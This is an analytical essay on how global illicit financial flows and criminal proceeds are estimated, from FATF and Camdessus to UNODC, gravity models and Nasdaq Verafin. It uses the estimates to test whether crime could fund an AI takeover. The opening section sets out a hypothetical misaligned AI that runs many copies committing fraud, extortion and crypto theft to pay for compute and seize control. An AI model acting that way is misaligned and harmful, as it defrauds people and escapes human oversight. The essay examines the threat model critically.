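# The size of global illicit financial flows compared with the resources an AI takeover would require

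## The claim to be tested and the quantities to keep apart

An illicit financial flow is money that crosses a border and is illegally earned, moved or used. Governments and researchers have tried since the late 1980s to estimate these flows and the criminal income behind many of them, and their estimates run to trillions of dollars a year. The best known is 2 to 5 percent of world gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the world produces in a year), which *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) still gives as the long-standing estimate.

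The same trillions appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes the general fear that misaligned AI systems will disempower humans entirely, leading to a future that has little to do with anything people value. This is usually called a takeover, meaning that one or several AI systems gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. A system attempting this would need computers, electricity and probably human help, most of which costs money, and it might turn to crime to get that money.

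### The argument and the reply

The strongest version of the argument assumes that an AI system would capture only a small share of the total. If crime takes in $2 trillion a year, 1 percent of that is $20 billion, and 0.1 percent is $2 billion. Human criminals already make a lot of money from online fraud, extortion and cryptocurrency theft, none of which requires a body. An AI system could run thousands of copies doing the same work at all hours and in any language, without needing wages or fearing prison. If it is also better than people at persuasion or at finding software flaws, it should earn more per hour than they do. On this view, a lack of money would not constrain it for long.

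Doubters answer that nobody holds the trillions in illicit flows, because the total is a sum over many largely unrelated trades. Caulkins, in *A budding science of illegal markets*, compares nine of them, including drugs, firearms, human smuggling, illegal fishing and counterfeit goods, and finds enormous variation, partly because the goods and services differ so much physically. Being good at email fraud does not give anyone control of a fishing fleet. Much of the money is also spent soon after it arrives. Berry and Gundur (2024), in *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs*, a study of small and medium-sized criminal businesses, argue that a significant proportion of criminal proceeds goes on ordinary retail purchases in cash. Offenders with more to hide may pay a professional launderer, but the economist Ferwerda, in *The money laundering market*, describes that market as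 fragmented, with high search costs and local monopolies.

Case files support the same conclusion. Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* summarizes a meeting at which the researcher van Duyne described searching Dutch criminal files for large laundered fortunes. The authorities had seized small sums and ordinary assets, and the files showed no sign of criminal empires buying their way into the lawful economy. This is decent evidence about typical offenders but weaker evidence about exceptional ones, because a criminal who hid a fortune well would not appear in the files. That limitation matters because the argument about AI requires only one exceptional actor.

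Both sides can accept the same global total, but they disagree about how much of it one actor could take, keep and spend. Human criminals spend part of their income on food, rent and paying helpers, and an AI system would avoid some of those costs, which is a difficulty for the doubters. The AI would have other costs, though, starting with the computing power it runs on.

### What the words cover

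Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating different quantities as one. The closest thing to an official definition of an illicit financial flow is in the *Conceptual Framework for the Statistical Measurement of Illicit Financial Flows* (2020), published by the UN's crime office (UNODC) and its trade and development body (UNCTAD). To qualify, a flow must be illicit in its origin, transfer or use. It must also reflect an exchange of value, which includes barter as well as money, and it must cross a border or pass from a resident of one country to a resident of another. According to UNCTAD, the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the framework in March 2022.

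"Illicit" is a wider word than "illegal". The UN framework includes aggressive tax avoidance by multinational companies, which it describes as generally lawful. *Measures that Miss the Mark* (Hunter, 2018) compares the definitions used by different bodies. The World Bank excludes lawful tax planning, and the African Development Bank's definition covers money illegally earned, transferred or used, without mentioning a border. If a company lawfully shifts $100 of profit to a low-tax country and a drug dealer spends $100 at home, the UN definition counts only the company's $100, while the African Development Bank's wording covers only the dealer's.

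*Estimating illicit financial flows* (Cobham and Janský, 2020) classifies illicit flows by the nature of the capital, which is the most useful division for asking what an AI system could take. Tax abuse and market abuse mostly involve money of lawful origin that is handled illicitly, while in theft and criminal markets the money itself is illegal. A multinational that shifts its profits still owns them, and they are no more available to a criminal than the rest of the company's money. A total that includes shifted profits therefore overstates what crime brings in.

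Hunter also objects that, although the definitions are broad, the prominent estimates rely on gaps in trade and balance-of-payments data, which largely miss money from crime. A headline figure for illicit financial flows can therefore be large and still contain rather little criminal income. SDG16 Now, a website on the UN development goal that includes the indicator for these flows, reports that there are no official data for the indicator yet, so the estimates can't be checked against an official total.

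The remaining terms are easier to see in an invented case. A fraud gang takes $1,000 from a pensioner, who then spends $200 on a lawyer. The pensioner's loss is $1,200. The gang's proceeds of crime, which is the same thing as its criminal revenue, are $1,000. It spent $400 on phone lines, stolen contact lists and callers, so its profit is $600. A launderer charges $100 to make the money look lawful, and the gang's members live on another $300. What remains is $200, and this is the net investable profit, the only part that could pay for anything ambitious. (Had the police seized some of the money on the way, that would come off too.)

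The loss from a crime can be larger or smaller than the proceeds. A thief who sells a $1,000 laptop for $200 has caused a loss five times the proceeds. A drug dealer may take $100 from a willing customer who reports no loss. Money laundering adds no income, since it is done to proceeds that already exist. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking and other transnational organized crimes*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimate that the world's criminal proceeds in 2009 were about $2.1 trillion, of which about $1.6 trillion was available for laundering. Adding the two figures would count the $1.6 trillion twice.

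### Flow and stock, gross and net, transfer and new value

A flow is measured over a period, and a stock is measured at a moment. Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* gives the example of a bank account, whose balance is wealth (a stock) and whose monthly interest is income (a flow). Similarly, a dealer who takes in $1,000 a month and spends $950 of it has a flow of $12,000 a year but a stock of only $600 at the end of the year. The global crime totals are all flows. Buying something large, such as a data center, requires either the stock or a flow that continues uninterrupted for years.

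The gap between gross and net grows with the length of the supply chain. Suppose an importer buys a packet of drugs abroad for $20 and sells it to a wholesaler for $40. The wholesaler sells it to a street dealer for $60, and the dealer sells it to users for $100. The three domestic sales add up to $200, though the users paid only $100. The UN framework subtracts what each seller paid for inputs, which leaves a combined net income of $80. The three sellers still have to cover their living expenses and pay anyone who works for them out of that $80, so their net investable profit is well below their net income.

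Pietschmann and Walker's figures for cocaine in 2009 show the same shrinkage in a real market. Users paid about $85 billion. Production costs, which went mainly to farmers in the Andes, were only about $1 billion. They call the remaining $84 billion gross profit, although much of it must have been the ordinary earnings of small dealers. They then assumed that traffickers launder only income above a threshold, which they set at GDP per head minus savings, roughly what a person lives on. On that assumption, 92 percent of wholesale profits but only 46 percent of retail profits were available for laundering, a total of $53 billion. About $26 billion of that left the country where the traffickers had made it.

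One trade in one year can therefore yield $85 billion, $84 billion, $53 billion or $26 billion, depending on what is measured. The authors warn that these results depend on many assumptions, including the number of traffickers, and the exact percentages are unreliable. The direction is more believable, since retail income is split among many more people, who have less left after living expenses. Even the $53 billion was the combined total for all the world's cocaine traffickers.

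The last distinction is between moving existing money and producing something new. A thief who takes $100 gains what the victim loses, so the world is no richer. *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* calls such crimes predatory and separates them from market-based crimes such as drug dealing, which supply new goods and services to willing buyers and so add to national income. National accountants count an illegal sale as production if both parties agree to it. They do not record an ordinary theft as a transaction, because the victim did not agree to it.

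This affects how to read any statement that crime "equals" some percentage of GDP. Three thieves could steal the same $100 from one another in a year and generate $300 of proceeds without producing anything. The percentage gives a sense of scale, but it is not the share of world output that criminals take. A stolen dollar still buys as much as any other, so the distinction matters more for how much criminals can raise. Theft is limited by what victims own and thieves can take, while an illegal market is limited by what customers will pay.

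### One stolen $100, counted three ways

Double counting can inflate a total even when every entry in it is correct. Suppose a thief transfers $100 from a victim's bank account to another account in the same country, then to an account abroad, and then to an account in a third country, with no fees.

| Step | New criminal income | Money arriving in an account | Money crossing a border |
|---|---|---|---|
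| Victim to first account | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| First account to second | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Second account to third | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $100 | $300 | $200 |

A criminologist who measures proceeds finds $100. An analyst who totals the suspicious deposits reported by the three banks finds $300. Someone who adds the banks' figure to a separate estimate of cross-border flows, to get a complete picture of dirty money, arrives at $500. The $200 in the last column also depends on a convention. The UN indicator covers both inward and outward flows, so adding up every country's own figure would count each crossing twice and turn the $200 into $400.

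However the flows are counted, the thief can spend at most $100. UNODC and UNCTAD's remedy is to account separately for the generation of illicit income and for its management, meaning what people do with the income afterwards. In the example, the theft is domestic, so it generates no illicit financial flow, and both border crossings fall under management. The rule is clear but difficult to apply because the illicit origin of money becomes harder to establish as the money moves further from the crime, as UNODC and UNCTAD acknowledge.

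### From a global total to one actor's budget

A fair test of the claim starts from a global total, the figure most favorable to it, and subtracts whatever is not criminal income. The deduction can be large. In estimates that Pietschmann and Walker reproduce, Peter Reuter put unlawful earnings in the United States in 1990 at $471 billion, including $262 billion from tax evasion. Without tax evasion, the total is $209 billion.

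The next step is to subtract costs from revenue, which leaves the money an actor could invest. After that, the record of what any single gang, company, hacking group or state has ever obtained is better evidence than the totals. But that record covers humans, and the argument is about an AI that does not tire, so it also matters whether more effort would bring in more money or run short of victims and customers. Only the sum left after these steps should be compared with the cost of frontier compute (the computing power used to train and run the most capable AI models) and the size of the world economy.

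This test uses the global total as an upper reference. If a plan costs more than all the world's criminals take in together, no plausible share of existing crime will pay for it, and the exact total hardly matters. If the plan costs less, we can conclude almost nothing about whether one actor could afford it.

Reuter has objected that knowing the total amount of laundered money "serves no important policy purpose" and that no method could produce a credible figure anyway. Ferwerda (2023) quotes this objection in *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?* and partly disagrees. Ferwerda thinks estimates are worth attempting, but grants that present ones can only distinguish orders of magnitude, such as millions from billions, and cannot reliably show whether an anti-laundering policy works. An order of magnitude is often enough for an upper reference. Thoumi, another member of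 the Canadian panel, called the popular figures "statistical pornography" but then allowed that questions often don't demand much accuracy and that some counting is necessary just to refute the sillier numbers.

An upper reference of this kind sums what human criminals obtain against the current defenses of victims, banks and police, so it does not cap what an AI system could obtain. A system that found a new kind of theft would add to the total instead of taking a share of it, and money that a system earned lawfully would not be counted.

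## Tracing the 2 to 5 percent of world GDP estimate to its source

The 2 to 5 percent range became famous through a speech in February 1998. Its lower end probably dates from about 1990 and seems to come from an estimate of drug money.

### Drug sales multiplied by four

In July 1989 the leaders of seven large industrial countries (the G7) set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international standards against money laundering. One of the three working groups behind its first report, FATF (1990), dealt with laundering statistics and methods.

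Pietschmann and Walker set out the calculation. FATF estimated that drug users in the United States and Europe spent about $124 billion a year in the late 1980s. It assumed that criminals laundered between two thirds and 70 percent of this, or about $85 billion. It also assumed, in effect, that drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundered money, which gave a global total of $340 billion, or about 2 percent of world GDP.

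The estimate depends most on the assumption that drugs account for a quarter of unlawful earnings. Reuter estimated that drugs made up about a fifth of unlawful earnings in the United States in 1990 if tax evasion is included, and almost half if it is not. On those shares, $85 billion of drug money implies a total of about $410 billion with tax evasion and $180 billion without it. The $85 billion may also have been an upper limit, since a later paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives the laundered share as 50 to 70 percent. However, the estimate counts drug sales in only two markets but divides by world GDP, which would make the final percentage too low.

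Van Duyne (1994), in *Money-Laundering*, raised a different objection to FATF's method, which assumed that police intercept 10 percent of the drug trade. Under that assumption, if police seize 10 tons, dealers must have shipped 100 tons and sold 90. But if police catch 20 percent, dealers shipped 50 tons and sold 40, so the estimate is more than twice too high. If they catch 5 percent, the estimate is less than half the true figure. Nobody can observe the interception rate directly, because it depends on the size of the drug trade, which the method is meant to find.

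Van Duyne also criticized the use of street prices, because small dealers receive most of that money and have little left to launder. Reuter makes the same point in *Anti-money laundering overkill?*. Multiplying every gram by its street price and assuming that criminals launder two thirds of the result treats money that street dealers spend on rent like the large profits of importers.

FATF tried to improve on its first attempt by asking national experts to bring estimates for their own countries to a meeting in Paris in November 1995. According to the meeting report circulated by FinCEN (1996), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, the vast majority of members lacked the data for a credible estimate. Some of those who did produce a figure had reused the seizure method of 1990.

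A longer effort followed between 1996 and 2000. FATF hired Reuter to start with the drug market, which it expected to be easier to measure than other crimes. The result was a range of $45 billion to $280 billion. The upper end is about six times the lower, even though drugs are one of the better-studied illegal markets. Thoumi, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Economics*, calls the estimate probably the most serious attempt of its kind. FATF never published a total for all crime, and Levi and Reuter say in a survey of research on money laundering that the effort failed.

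### From "consensus" numbers to a consensus range

On 18 October 1994 the Financial Times reported an estimate by British and American officials that criminals laundered roughly $500 billion a year, about 2 percent of world GDP. In the IMF's magazine, Finance & Development (1997), IMF adviser Quirk traces the figure to this report, finds no stated basis for it, and guesses that somebody had informally updated FATF's earlier work.

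Quirk also explains why people used such numbers. Economists' estimates of the underground economy ranged from 4 to 33 percent of GDP for the United States and from 1 to 15 percent for Britain. Because the estimates varied so widely, people had settled on "consensus" numbers. Quirk's article used the word in this sense a year before the famous speech.

Michel Camdessus, the head of the IMF, gave the estimate in a speech to a FATF meeting in Paris on 10 February 1998. He said that "2 to 5 percent of global GDP would probably be a consensus range" (Camdessus, 1998), but he cited no study. He also warned that "we cannot guarantee the accuracy of our figures" and said that his audience certainly had a better evaluation. FATF was still trying to produce a documented figure of its own, and that attempt soon failed.

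The 2 percent matches both FATF's calculation and the newspaper's number, but the source of the 5 percent is less clear. Pietschmann and Walker report that the World Bank traces the range to a 1996 IMF paper by the economist Vito Tanzi, but they complain that no supporting material shows how anyone established it. The only calculation of Tanzi's that they describe is an estimate of cash in the American drug trade, about $5 billion a year. Thoumi once spent two days at IMF headquarters looking for someone who could explain the figure, and told the panel convened by Department of Justice Canada that it had no real basis.

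The hedges in Camdessus's estimate soon disappeared. Judah's article for the Independent, *Dirty money is now big business*, quotes him on the scale of laundering but omits the words "would probably be a consensus range", then converts the percentage into as much as $1,500 billion. The older figure of $500 billion also stayed in use. In May 1998, within three months of Camdessus's speech, President Clinton said in a speech quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus that criminals laundered "up to $500 billion" a year. His maximum was below the IMF's minimum of $590 billion in 1996 dollars. GAO's *Money Laundering* (2002), a report by auditors working for the US Congress, still used $500 billion. Levi and Reuter call such numbers "facts by repetition".

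Members of the Canadian panel thought budget incentives partly explained this, since an agency with a bigger problem can expect more funding. That is plausible, and van Duyne had warned of politically inflated estimates as early as 1994, but these incentives better explain why large estimates stay in use than where they came from.

### What UNODC averaged in 2011

Pietschmann and Walker wanted to know whether research since 1998 supported Camdessus's range. They gathered earlier studies, expressed each result as a percentage of GDP and averaged the percentages. The $2.1 trillion of proceeds and $1.6 trillion available for laundering come from these averages, which were 3.6 and 2.7 percent of world GDP.

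The averages rest on the four inputs below. Baker is the founder of Global Financial Integrity, a group that campaigns for financial transparency.

| Input | Proceeds, % of GDP | Laundered, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| FATF's 1990 formula with UNODC's drug sales for 2003 | none | 2.4 |
| Criminal income in six rich countries, scaled up to the world | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Raymond Baker's estimate of cross-border dirty money | none | 3.6 |
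| 19 published figures for the turnover of organized crime | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The estimates share many inputs, which makes the "surprising convergence" that Pietschmann and Walker found less surprising. Three of the four laundering figures use FATF's old assumption that criminals launder about 70 percent of their proceeds. To extend figures for rich countries to the world, Pietschmann and Walker multiplied by 1.4, because crime seems to weigh more heavily on poorer economies, and they derived that multiplier from Baker's estimates. The 19 turnover figures include one from the IMF and Interpol, two from earlier work by Walker and one from Baker's organization. Half of that last figure is UNODC's estimate of drug sales, which is also the starting point of the updated FATF formula.

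Seven of the 19 estimates come from one series by the economist Friedrich Schneider, with one for each year from 2001 to 2006 and an extension to 2009. Counting each author or organization once lowers the average only slightly, from 3.6 to about 3.3 percent.

A different weakness in the figure for rich countries is its reliance on a high estimate for Italy. National estimates of criminal income, excluding tax evasion, were 1.2 to 2.3 percent of GDP for the other five countries and 7.7 percent for Italy. Most of the Italian estimate came from SOS Impresa, an association of businesspeople formed to resist mafia extortion. Pietschmann and Walker judged the association's figure for drug income most probably a gross overestimate and replaced it with one a fifth as large, but they kept its figures for most other crimes. Without Italy, the weighted average falls from 2.5 to 2.0 percent. Multiplying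 by 1.4 then gives world proceeds of 2.8 percent of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion, instead of 3.5 percent.

Baker's 3.6 percent doesn't really belong in an average of criminal laundering, since about two thirds of it is commercial money, mostly moved to escape tax. Leaving it out lowers the average from 2.7 to about 2.5 percent, or $1.4 trillion.

The 70 percent figure itself rests mostly on assumptions, as Pietschmann and Walker admit. The studies they found supported anything from 40 to 80 percent, which would put the amount available for laundering in 2009 between $0.8 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Money available for laundering has not necessarily been laundered, but Jojarth, a specialist in transnational crime, cites the UNODC study for the claim that $1.6 trillion "was laundered" in 2009. It is easy to read the study this way because its executive summary switches between the two wordings.

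### Two ranges for the same number

The UNODC study gives two uncertainty ranges for the 3.6 percent estimate. The key findings give a range of 2.3 to 5.5 percent, or $1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The executive summary gives a "95% confidence interval" of 2.7 to 4.4 percent, or $1.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

The narrower range applies only to the 19 turnover figures. A confidence interval for an average estimates how much the average might change with a new set of similar studies. It cannot show whether the studies are all too high or all too low. The interval also assumes that the studies are independent, and counting each author or organization only once widens it to roughly 2 to 4.5 percent.

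The wider range averages the ends of that interval with the ends of the range for rich countries, which is 2.0 to 6.4 percent after scaling. It is safer to quote, but its construction is rough. The ordinary statistical lower bound for the six countries was 0.5 percent of GDP, and drug dealing alone would have accounted for almost all of that. Pietschmann and Walker judged this unrealistic and instead used the first quartile of the national estimates, which was higher.

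### How scope changes the answer

The total depends more on what is counted than on any of these corrections. The following figures all come from Pietschmann and Walker and refer to 2009.

| What the total covers | % of world GDP | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Transnational crime, available for laundering | 1.0 | $0.58 trillion |
| Transnational crime, proceeds | 1.5 | $0.87 trillion |
| All crime, available for laundering | 2.7 | $1.6 trillion |
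| All crime, proceeds | 3.6 | $2.1 trillion |
| All crime and tax evasion, proceeds, at rich countries' rates | 5.3 | $3.1 trillion |

The transnational figures start from a list of 12 trades that Global Financial Integrity compiled. Drugs make up half of the total and counterfeit goods 39 percent, while the rest includes human trafficking and illegal trade in oil, timber, wildlife and gold. The list omits theft, robbery, extortion and fraud as mainly domestic crimes, and the omission of fraud makes it a poor guide to what an AI system could take.

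Including tax evasion has the largest effect on the estimates. In the United States in 2000, illegal income came to 2.3 percent of GDP without it and about 8 percent with it. The 5.3 percent in the table is less reliable than the other figures because only three of the six countries had an estimate that included tax evasion. Pietschmann and Walker expected that including tax and customs offences would raise the laundering estimate towards the top of the IMF's range, and perhaps above it. The same study can therefore be cited for putting the dirty money of 2009 below $0.6 trillion or above $3 trillion.

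### Multiplying an old percentage by a new GDP

The estimate has lasted partly because a percentage of GDP is easy to update. Camdessus's range equaled $0.6 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 1996. Reuter converted it to $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion in 2004 dollars, and Pietschmann and Walker converted it to $1.2 trillion to $2.9 trillion for 2009. World GDP has since passed $100 trillion, and at that level the range is $2 trillion to $5 trillion. The upper end has more than tripled since 1996 because world GDP grew, with no new measurement of crime.

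The multiplication assumes that crime grows exactly as fast as the economy. The best long series, which Reuter and the economist Edwin Truman compiled for the United States, shows that it does not always do so. Their estimate for 1990, which leaves out tax evasion, was $209 billion, or 3.6 percent of GDP. Applying that percentage to the economy of 2000 gives about $350 billion, but their estimate for that year was $224 billion, because Americans were spending less on drugs and thieves were stealing less. The multiplication could also give too low a figure when some crime, such as online fraud, grows faster than GDP.

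Pietschmann and Walker reached $2.1 trillion the same way, by applying an average percentage to 2009 GDP. The turnover figures behind that percentage refer to years between 1994 and 2009. Applying it to today's GDP would give a figure near $4 trillion that looks recent but relies partly on data from the 1990s. Any such dollar amount should include two dates, one for the percentage and one for the GDP.

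### Reuter's objection and the case for the range

Reuter dismisses the 2 to 5 percent estimate as one of several large numbers cited "without serious support". In the mid-2000s, Reuter guessed that criminals laundered hundreds of billions of dollars a year, "probably only several", and that the total was unlikely to reach a trillion. Two percent of world GDP was then about $800 billion, so this guess is at or below the bottom of the range. Much of the difference comes from drugs. Reuter estimated retail drug sales at about $200 billion, compared with UNODC's $322 billion, and thought that most sellers had nothing to launder.

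This is also a guess, though it fits Reuter's other work. If criminals everywhere took in 2.3 percent of GDP, as Reuter and Truman estimated for the United States in 2000, world proceeds in 2004 would have been about $900 billion. Criminals would have spent some of that on living costs without laundering it, which leaves several hundred billion dollars. This is probably an underestimate, because crime seems to take a larger share of income in poorer countries.

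The range has more support than its origins suggest. Reuter and Truman built their American series from separate estimates for 34 crimes, without multiplying by four as FATF did, and it stayed between 2.3 and 4.0 percent of GDP from 1965 to 2000. They never had figures for more than 22 of the crimes in any one year and filled the gaps with straight lines, and the series measures proceeds rather than laundering. It is still evidence, gathered by a critic of the range, that criminal income in a large economy amounts to a few percent of GDP. Levi and Reuter accept that such estimates confirm that laundering is large enough to deserve governments' attention, but consider them too imprecise to guide policy.

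Drug sales also give a rough minimum for total criminal proceeds. Pietschmann and Walker considered $200 billion to $400 billion a reasonable range for drug sales, and fraud and theft add to that. Total proceeds in the late 2000s were therefore unlikely to be much below 1 percent of world GDP, and the national estimates give no indication that they reached 10 percent.

The 2 to 5 percent estimate is probably too high for money laundering unless it includes tax offences. It is reasonable for everything criminals take in, and $2.1 trillion is a usable central value for 2009, though the evidence would fit $1.5 trillion or $3 trillion nearly as well.

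## Checking the models behind global money laundering totals

John Walker, who later co-wrote the UNODC study of 2011, had already tried in the 1990s to calculate money laundering country by country. Walker (1999), in *How Big is Global Money Laundering?*, presents a fairly simple economic model built from public databases, and reports that its output comes close to a range of expert assessments. Its world total was $2.85 trillion a year, nearly twice the top of Camdessus's range. (The abstract prints "bn", which must be a misprint, since ECPR, a European association of political scientists, gives the figure in trillions.)

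Agreement with experts is weak support for the model, because the experts had no measurements either. But other researchers can check a model's steps one at a time.

### How the gravity model works

Walker's model first estimates how much money criminals in each country need to launder. For each type of offence, it multiplies the number of offences by the average proceeds per offence and by the share of those proceeds that offenders launder, then adds up the results.

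The model then predicts where the money goes, using a gravity model, a type of formula that economists also use for trade, commuting and migration. In Newton's law, the pull between two objects depends on their masses and the distance between them. Walker's version replaces mass with a country's attractiveness to launderers. In *Estimating money laundering flows with a gravity model-based simulation*, Ferwerda, van Saase and colleagues (2020) explain that such models assume that bank secrecy and a large GDP attract launderers, while corruption and conflict deter them.

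In its simplest form, the formula is:

F(i,j) = M(i) × [A(j) / D(i,j)] ÷ Σ [A(k) / D(i,k)]

F(i,j) is the flow from country i to country j, M(i) is the money that criminals send abroad from country i, A(j) is the attractiveness of country j, and D(i,j) is the distance between the two. The sum Σ runs over every country k except i, so the destinations' shares add up to 100 percent.

This example uses three invented countries, A, B and C. Criminals in A commit 10,000 frauds worth $10,000 each, for a total of $100 million, and sell $25 million of drugs. They launder 70 percent of the fraud money and 80 percent of the drug money, which comes to $90 million. They launder $30 million of that at home and send $60 million abroad. Criminals in B send $30 million abroad, and criminals in C send $20 million. The attractiveness scores are 4 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C. A and C are 1,000 kilometers apart,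 and B is 2,000 kilometers from both.

For money leaving A, the pull of B is 8/2 = 4 and the pull of C is 2/1 = 2. B therefore receives two thirds of the $60 million and C one third. The same calculation for the other two countries completes the table.

| Money from | To A | To B | To C | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | $40m | $20m | $60m |
| B | $20m | none | $10m | $30m |
| C | $10m | $10m | none | $20m |
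| Total received | $30m | $50m | $30m | $110m |

Newton's law divides by the square of the distance. If we do that here, B receives about $37 million instead of $50 million, and C receives $40 million instead of $30 million, which makes C the largest destination. The total is still $110 million, because attractiveness and distance affect only where the money goes. Walker's $2.85 trillion total therefore depended entirely on the crime figures and the laundering percentages, and the gravity formula doesn't make it more credible.

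### Estimating proceeds in Australia

Walker first worked out these percentages for Australia in 1995, from a consensus among Australian criminologists. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Money laundering in and through Australia, 2004* describes an update in which Walker's consultancy took part. The researchers sent questionnaires to police agencies, academics and foreign financial intelligence units (the government offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious payments). They got 39 replies, only 14 from Australian law enforcement.

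The Australian replies implied criminal proceeds of A$3.8 billion a year, of which criminals laundered A$2.8 billion. The researchers also estimated laundering from published estimates of the cost of crime and UNODC's figures for the drug trade, which gave A$6.3 billion. Most of the difference came from laundered drug money, which was about A$300 million in the survey estimate and roughly A$3 billion in the second. The study's final estimate was A$4.5 billion, close to the midpoint.

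Estimates for one of the two largest crimes differ tenfold in a rich country with good records, which gives some idea of how uncertain the same step must be for the whole world. Even the higher total, though, is far below the A$14.7 billion to A$36.7 billion that Camdessus's range would imply for Australia. The chosen figure of A$4.5 billion is about 0.6 percent of Australian GDP. The institute suggests that strong financial controls keep Australia below the world average, and it admits that the survey could have missed crimes that officials never learn of. Australia's low total also fits the earlier conclusion that 2 to 5 percent is too high for laundering if tax offences are excluded.

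In a similar check, researchers at Utrecht and the Australian National University also found that Walker's estimate of the money Dutch crime generates for laundering was 30 to 40 percent too high, according to ECPR.

### What Ferwerda and colleagues changed

For two decades nobody had estimated the attractiveness and distance weights from data. Ferwerda and colleagues, who call the original weights an "ad-hoc guess", replaced them with weights estimated from every suspicious transaction report filed in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2014. Dutch banks, notaries and other businesses report unusual transactions, and the country's financial intelligence unit passes on the ones it considers suspicious. The team also had reports from 2015 to 2018 but left them out because an arrest can lead the authorities to reclassify older transactions.

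They then ran a regression to see which characteristics of a country were associated with more suspicious money flowing to or from the Netherlands. The results supported some of Walker's assumptions. Larger economies sent and received more, and doubling the distance cut the value of the flow by about 64 percent. A shared language or religion increased the flow.

Other assumptions fit the data less well. Of two destinations with the same GDP, the one with twice the income per head received less than half as much money. Conflict in the destination country did not reduce the flow, and the number of reports was higher where there was more conflict. The effect of corruption at the destination was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Bank secrecy, perhaps the most obvious attraction for a launderer, was not tested because the best index covered only 82 jurisdictions.

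Suspicious transaction reports cover only what banks notice, which could bias the weights. In the Dutch data, more suspicious money went to countries whose financial intelligence units belong to the Egmont Group, a network for cooperation against laundering. Cooperation may help the authorities recognize suspicious payments, which is at least as likely an explanation as launderers not minding the cooperation. The reported values can also mislead. In Australia, suspicious reports for 2003-04 totaled A$123.5 billion at face value, but A$122.4 billion came from a few transactions that probably never went through. Ferwerda and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging shares based on the value of reports with shares based on their number.

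The team made a larger extrapolation when it applied the Dutch weights to flows between 187 countries. This assumes that the factors that draw criminal money to or from the Netherlands work the same way everywhere. Under one of those weights, neighboring countries exchange less suspicious money than their closeness would predict. That weight must rest largely on the Netherlands' borders with Belgium and Germany, but the simulation applies it to every border in the world. The researchers call their results preliminary and consider them more realistic for rich countries.

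They also took the amount of criminal money in each country from an earlier study, so the new data improved the estimates of where the money flows but did not test the total. In the 2023 chapter on dark numbers, Ferwerda acknowledged that the simulation still relied on expert judgment carried over from the older models. One of the expert surveys behind Walker's model had a response rate of only 10 percent.

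### The same $358 billion, counted five times

Walker's model followed money only across the first border. Ferwerda and colleagues modeled further crossings because launderers in their case files typically used four to six countries. In each round of the simulation, every country passes on the foreign criminal money it received in the previous round. After the fifth border crossing, the money stays where it is.

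The simulation estimates three quantities for each country: domestic criminal money that stays there, foreign criminal money that ends up there, and "throughflows", which arrive and leave again. Its world totals for 2014 were $541 billion in domestic laundering, $358 billion in foreign money at its final destination and $1,434 billion in throughflows. Together these come to $2.3 trillion, or 3 percent of world GDP.

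The throughflows are the same $358 billion, counted once in each of the four countries it passed through on the way to the fifth. The researchers disclose this, and the separate figures are useful to governments, because Latvian officials, for example, have to deal with money passing through Latvia even if it ends up in London. But criminals had only $899 billion to launder ($541 billion plus $358 billion), or about 1.2 percent of world GDP.

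The world total therefore depends heavily on the assumed number of border crossings.

| Border crossings assumed | World total | Share of GDP | Money that criminals actually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.9 trillion | 1.2% | $0.9 trillion |
| 5 | $2.3 trillion | 3.0% | $0.9 trillion |
| 10 | $4.1 trillion | 5.3% | $0.9 trillion |

Ferwerda and colleagues report that their results are robust to assuming anywhere from one to ten transfers, and that four or six transfers give almost the same results as five, with correlations above 0.99. These correlations show that the pattern across countries barely changes, but the total still rises by $358 billion with each extra transfer. Anyone who cites the 3 percent figure as confirmation of Camdessus's range is relying on the choice of five transfers.

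The national results have moved a lot as well. The earlier Utrecht study put laundering in the Netherlands at €18 billion to €25 billion, about 5 percent of Dutch GDP. The 2020 simulation put it at $14 billion, or 1.6 percent, throughflows included. The economist Brigitte Unger worked on both. Nearly three quarters of the simulated throughflows also pass through countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, which is where the model is least reliable. (Economists have used gravity models for offshore money too, with better data on the flows themselves.)

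### Nasdaq Verafin's $4.4 trillion

The most prominent recent total comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells banks software for detecting financial crime. Its *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit financial activity in 2025 at $4.4 trillion, or 3.8 percent of world GDP. The company's figure for 2023 was $3.1 trillion, so its estimate rose by 19.2 percent a year, while the world economy grew by 3.6 percent. The company benefits if the problem is large and growing, but that alone doesn't make the number wrong, so its method deserves more attention than its commercial interest.

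The consultancies Celent and Oliver Wyman did the research. Celent began with more than 500 existing estimates and reports from governments, companies, campaign groups and news media, and extrapolated from them to countries that had none. It then compared the sum with global estimates from bodies such as the IMF and the UN, and rebalanced the national and regional figures using economic data and indices of criminal activity. Because the global estimates helped to shape the model, its answer isn't independent support for the range of 2 to 5 percent of GDP, even though it falls within it.

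The reported growth is harder to accept than the level. Celent raised global estimates from earlier years to 2025 levels to account for economic growth and "technological advances that abet financial crime". The methodology section does not give the size of the technology adjustment.

In the extreme case where every input to the 2025 total was two years old, the adjustments alone would produce the whole reported surge, with no new observations of crime. Raising $3.1 trillion by 3.6 percent a year for economic growth gives $3.3 trillion, and raising that by another 15 percent a year for technology gives $4.4 trillion.

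Verafin's actual model contained some new data, because its sources include police forces and fraud centers that publish figures every year. So part of the growth is probably real and part is assumed, but readers can't separate the two from the published method. Verafin could show the split by publishing the 2025 total without the technology adjustment.

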